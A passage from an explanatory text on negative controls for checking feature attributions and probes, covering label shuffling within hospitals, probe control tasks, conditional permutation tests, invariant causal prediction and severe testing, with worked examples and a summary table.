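The last row is an intervention, so even a successful edit doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because some of the "random" SAEs could still learn a good deal. In those SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still lets it reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature it was originally orthogonal to. But they also made artificial data with 3,200 known features, and three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of them while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

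### Shuffling the labels

Another negative control keeps the features and shuffles the labels among the cases. A model trained on the shuffled labels shows how well the analysis can do when the features have no real relationship to the labels. This comparison exposes flukes and some programming errors, but a model that relies on a shortcut will still easily outperform the shuffled one, because shuffling all the labels breaks the shortcut's link with them too.

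Shuffling labels only within each hospital can catch shortcuts that shuffling all the labels misses. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients at hospital A have COVID, compared with 20 of 100 at hospital B. A certain style of letter appears on 90% of A's X-rays and 10% of B's, whether or not the patient is ill. Diagnosing COVID by whether the letter is present is right 74% of the time. If we shuffle all 200 labels, accuracy falls to about 50%, so the letter seems informative. If we shuffle the labels only *within* each hospital, A still has 80 positive patients and B still has 20, so accuracy stays at about 74%. The letter therefore predicts COVID only because it indicates which hospital took the X-ray.

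This check can't help if every positive image comes from one hospital and every negative image from the other, because shuffling within hospitals then changes nothing.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same approach for probes that predict whether activations from a model's chain of thought will recover an answer when patched in. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. All 50 original probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

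### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Most English words are usually used as one part of speech, so a flexible probe that can identify individual words from the activations can memorise that "table" is a noun, even if the activations contain no information about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each distinct word a random part of speech and use it every time the word appears, so "table" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words and memorising what goes with each. Its *selectivity* is

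$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger neural network learns nonsense almost as well. Its 97.3% is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe relied on the relevant structure.

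Selectivity can also be low because a layer makes it very easy to tell words apart, so any probe will do well on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest this explanation for ELMo's first layer, where a linear probe was slightly more accurate than on the second layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a sharper conflict between two tests of its new type of probe. The probe was 74.5% accurate on a control task, making it the least selective of the probes compared, but the other test suggested the opposite. The researchers question the assumption that a representation can't contain information that helps predict random labels.

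*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The task therefore measures how well a probe memorises words rather than how well it could work out grammar from context by itself.

Even a perfectly selective probe only shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

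### Does the feature still predict once we know the others?

A feature that merely accompanies a cause should stop being useful once we know the cause. Let $X_j$ be the feature and $X_{-j}$ all the other features. The feature adds nothing if

$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \mid X_{-j})$$

In the earlier table of 1,000 days, storms broke on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of high-pressure days, whichever way the barometer's needle pointed. The needle predicts storms on its own but fails this conditional test.

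With one other feature, we can simply compare cases that have the same value of it. With hundreds, hardly any two cases match exactly, so researchers create stand-ins for the feature:

- *Conditional permutation* shuffles the feature's values, but only among cases with similar values of the other features.
- *Knockoffs* are artificial copies of the features. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but the method creates it without looking at the target.

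They then measure how much worse the model's predictions become when a stand-in $\tilde X_j$ replaces the real feature:

$$\Delta_j = E\left[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\right] - E\left[L\big(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j})\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $L$ measures its error. If $\Delta_j$ is clearly above zero, the feature contains information about the target that the others lack. Watson (2021) developed a test of this kind in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* and applied it to gene sets in breast cancer. Testing whole sets makes sense there because many individual genes carry the same signal.

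Ordinary shuffling is less suitable because it ignores the other features. It would pair low needle readings with high-pressure days far more often than they occur together, so a model that relied partly on the needle would predict less accurately even though the needle adds no information beyond the other features.

The conditional test rules out a proxy only if someone has measured the true cause accurately. Suppose the air pressure record is wrong on one day in ten, at random. Among days recorded as low-pressure, a storm breaks on 59% of days when the needle is low but only 16% of days when it is high. The needle passes the test because it helps correct errors in the record.

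Suppressors pass too, because they improve a model's predictions by cancelling noise. Testing each feature on its own as well separates these cases:

| Feature | Predicts on its own | Predicts once we know the others |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer needle, pressure measured accurately | Yes | No |
| Barometer needle, pressure not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressor | No | Yes |
| One of two switches for a hallway light | No | Yes |
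| Air pressure | Yes | Yes |

Like the suppressor, the hallway switch predicts only in combination with other features, but flipping it changes the light. A feature with this pattern therefore needs further examination before anyone discards it.

Real causes can also fail the conditional test, like the mutation in the earlier example that shortened lives by making cells divide faster. Some features pass because the target causes them. For example, wet streets are evidence of a storm even when we know the air pressure.

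### Relations that hold in every setting

Data from several places offer another kind of check. If a feature's relation to the target depends on local habits, it should differ between places with different habits. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a formal method. It looks for sets of features $S$ for which

$$P(Y^e \mid X^e_S = x) = P(Y^f \mid X^f_S = x)$$

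for every value $x$ and every pair of settings $e$ and $f$. The settings could be hospitals, time periods or experiments. The complete set of the target's direct causes meets this condition as long as the settings don't change how those causes produce the target. Other sets may meet it too, so the method keeps only the features that appear in *every* set that passes.

Suppose two hospitals want to know why some pneumonia patients die. A blood infection raises the risk of death from 10% to 40%. Half of the patients at hospital A have one, compared with 20% at hospital B. Each hospital has a portable X-ray machine that prints a "P" on its images. Hospital A uses it for 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others, while hospital B uses it for half of each group.

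| Set of features | Risk of death at A | Risk of death at B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% | No |
| Letter | 34% with "P", 16% without | 16% with "P", 16% without | No |
| Infection | 40% with, 10% without | 40% with, 10% without | Yes |
| Infection and letter | 40% with infection, 10% without, whatever the letter | The same | Yes |

Two sets pass, and infection is the only feature in both, so the method correctly names infection and leaves out the letter.

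Suppose that both hospitals use the portable machine for every infected patient and for nobody else, and that neither records infections. At both hospitals, the risk is 40% with the letter and 10% without it. The empty set still fails because the overall risks are still 25% and 16%, so the method identifies the letter as a cause of death. This mistake occurs because the hospitals have different infection rates, while the method assumes they don't differ in any unmeasured factor that affects both the letter and the outcome. Data from a third hospital that used the machine differently would reveal the mistake. So would recording infections, because infection alone and the letter alone would then both pass, and since those two sets share no feature, the method would identify no causes.

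With real data, each set has to pass a statistical test. If each test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\hat S$ is the set of features the method names and $S^*$ is the set of true causes. The reason is simple. Whenever the true set passes, nothing outside it can be in every set that passes. Small samples make the method more cautious, because more sets pass and they have less in common. With only one setting, the empty set is valid too, so the method normally names nothing.

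The method can also reject good features. If hospital B treated blood infections better, the risk for infected patients would differ between the hospitals, and even the true cause would fail. Signs of a disease can fail too, because they are its effects. Suppose that 90% of people with COVID and 10% of other patients have cloudy lungs on an X-ray. In a hospital where half of the patients have COVID, 90% of those with cloudy lungs have it. In a hospital where only 10% of patients have COVID, 50% of those with cloudy lungs have it. Cloudy lungs fail because the method tests for causes of the target, but they are still a real sign of the disease and not a shortcut.

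### Severe tests and the claims they support

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute it. Emmert-Streib (2022) builds on this idea in *Severe testing with high-dimensional omics data for enhancing biomedical scientific discovery*, extending the gene removal procedure used on cancer signatures to other kinds of molecule and other complex diseases, such as diabetes and Alzheimer's. ("Omics" data measure thousands of genes, proteins or other molecules at once.) Researchers replace the original molecules with substitutes that have different functions and see whether the result changes. The test needs no new experiments, so researchers could apply it before spending money on a drug.

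Emmert-Streib repeats the conclusion that the breast and prostate cancer signatures lack a sensible biological meaning. But failing such a test is weak evidence against a mechanism when a common cause lets most substitutes succeed. If 95% of real mechanisms and 99% of false ones fail, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and lowers a 30% probability that the mechanism is real only to 29%. Passing would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 5. The framework is therefore useful for finding unusually specific signatures but not for refuting the others.

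Modhukur, Patel and Lingasamy (2026), in *Beyond XAI*, propose deciding first what the claim is and then which evidence it needs. They consider molecules that attribution methods have picked out as important to a model's predictions about cancer:

| Claim about the molecule | Evidence it needs | Evidence it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts how patients will do | Accurate measurement and success in new groups of patients | Proof that it affects the tumour |
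| Blocking it would treat the cancer | Experiments in which changing it changes the disease | – |
| A drug could use it to find tumour cells | It is accessible on tumour cells and much rarer on healthy ones | Proof that the tumour depends on it |

They also ask researchers to state in advance which result would count most strongly against their claim. Suitable controls include shuffled labels, random gene sets of the same size, and adjustment for proliferation. Their reporting system distinguishes between a failed test, a test that was too small to be informative, and a test that nobody has done.

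Modhukur and colleagues apply the proposal to a paper that two of them worked on, whose title called the gene *NR5A1* a "candidate biomarker and druggable target". They now consider both labels too strong. The supporting laboratory test compared 18 genes in only ten tumours without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the genes mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05. This is the same problem as in the salmon example, on a smaller scale. The proposal is untested, and Modhukur and colleagues recommend checking whether independent raters would reach the same judgements.

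### Which checks detect which problems

The table below assumes enough data for each check to work. For features inside a network, the conditional test requires knowing which other features the network uses, so ablation or patching is usually better when possible.

| Why the feature predicts | Checks that can detect it | Checks that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, such as proliferation | Random features of matched size, if the cause affects many features; conditional test, if someone has measured the cause well | Shuffling all the labels; invariance, if the link is the same in every setting |
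| Shortcut, such as a letter on an X-ray | Shuffling labels within each hospital; conditional test that includes the hospital; invariance, if the hospitals have different habits | Shuffling all the labels; invariance, if the hospitals share the shortcut |
| Response to illness, such as a blood test at 4 am | Conditional test that includes the severity of illness; invariance, if staff order tests differently | Shuffling all the labels; conditional test, if the records describe severity poorly |
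| Suppressor, such as an electrode that records only noise | Testing the feature on its own | Conditional test; random features of matched size |
| Internal feature that the network doesn't use | Conditional test that includes the features it does use; untrained networks, if the information comes straight from the input | Shuffling all the labels; control tasks |
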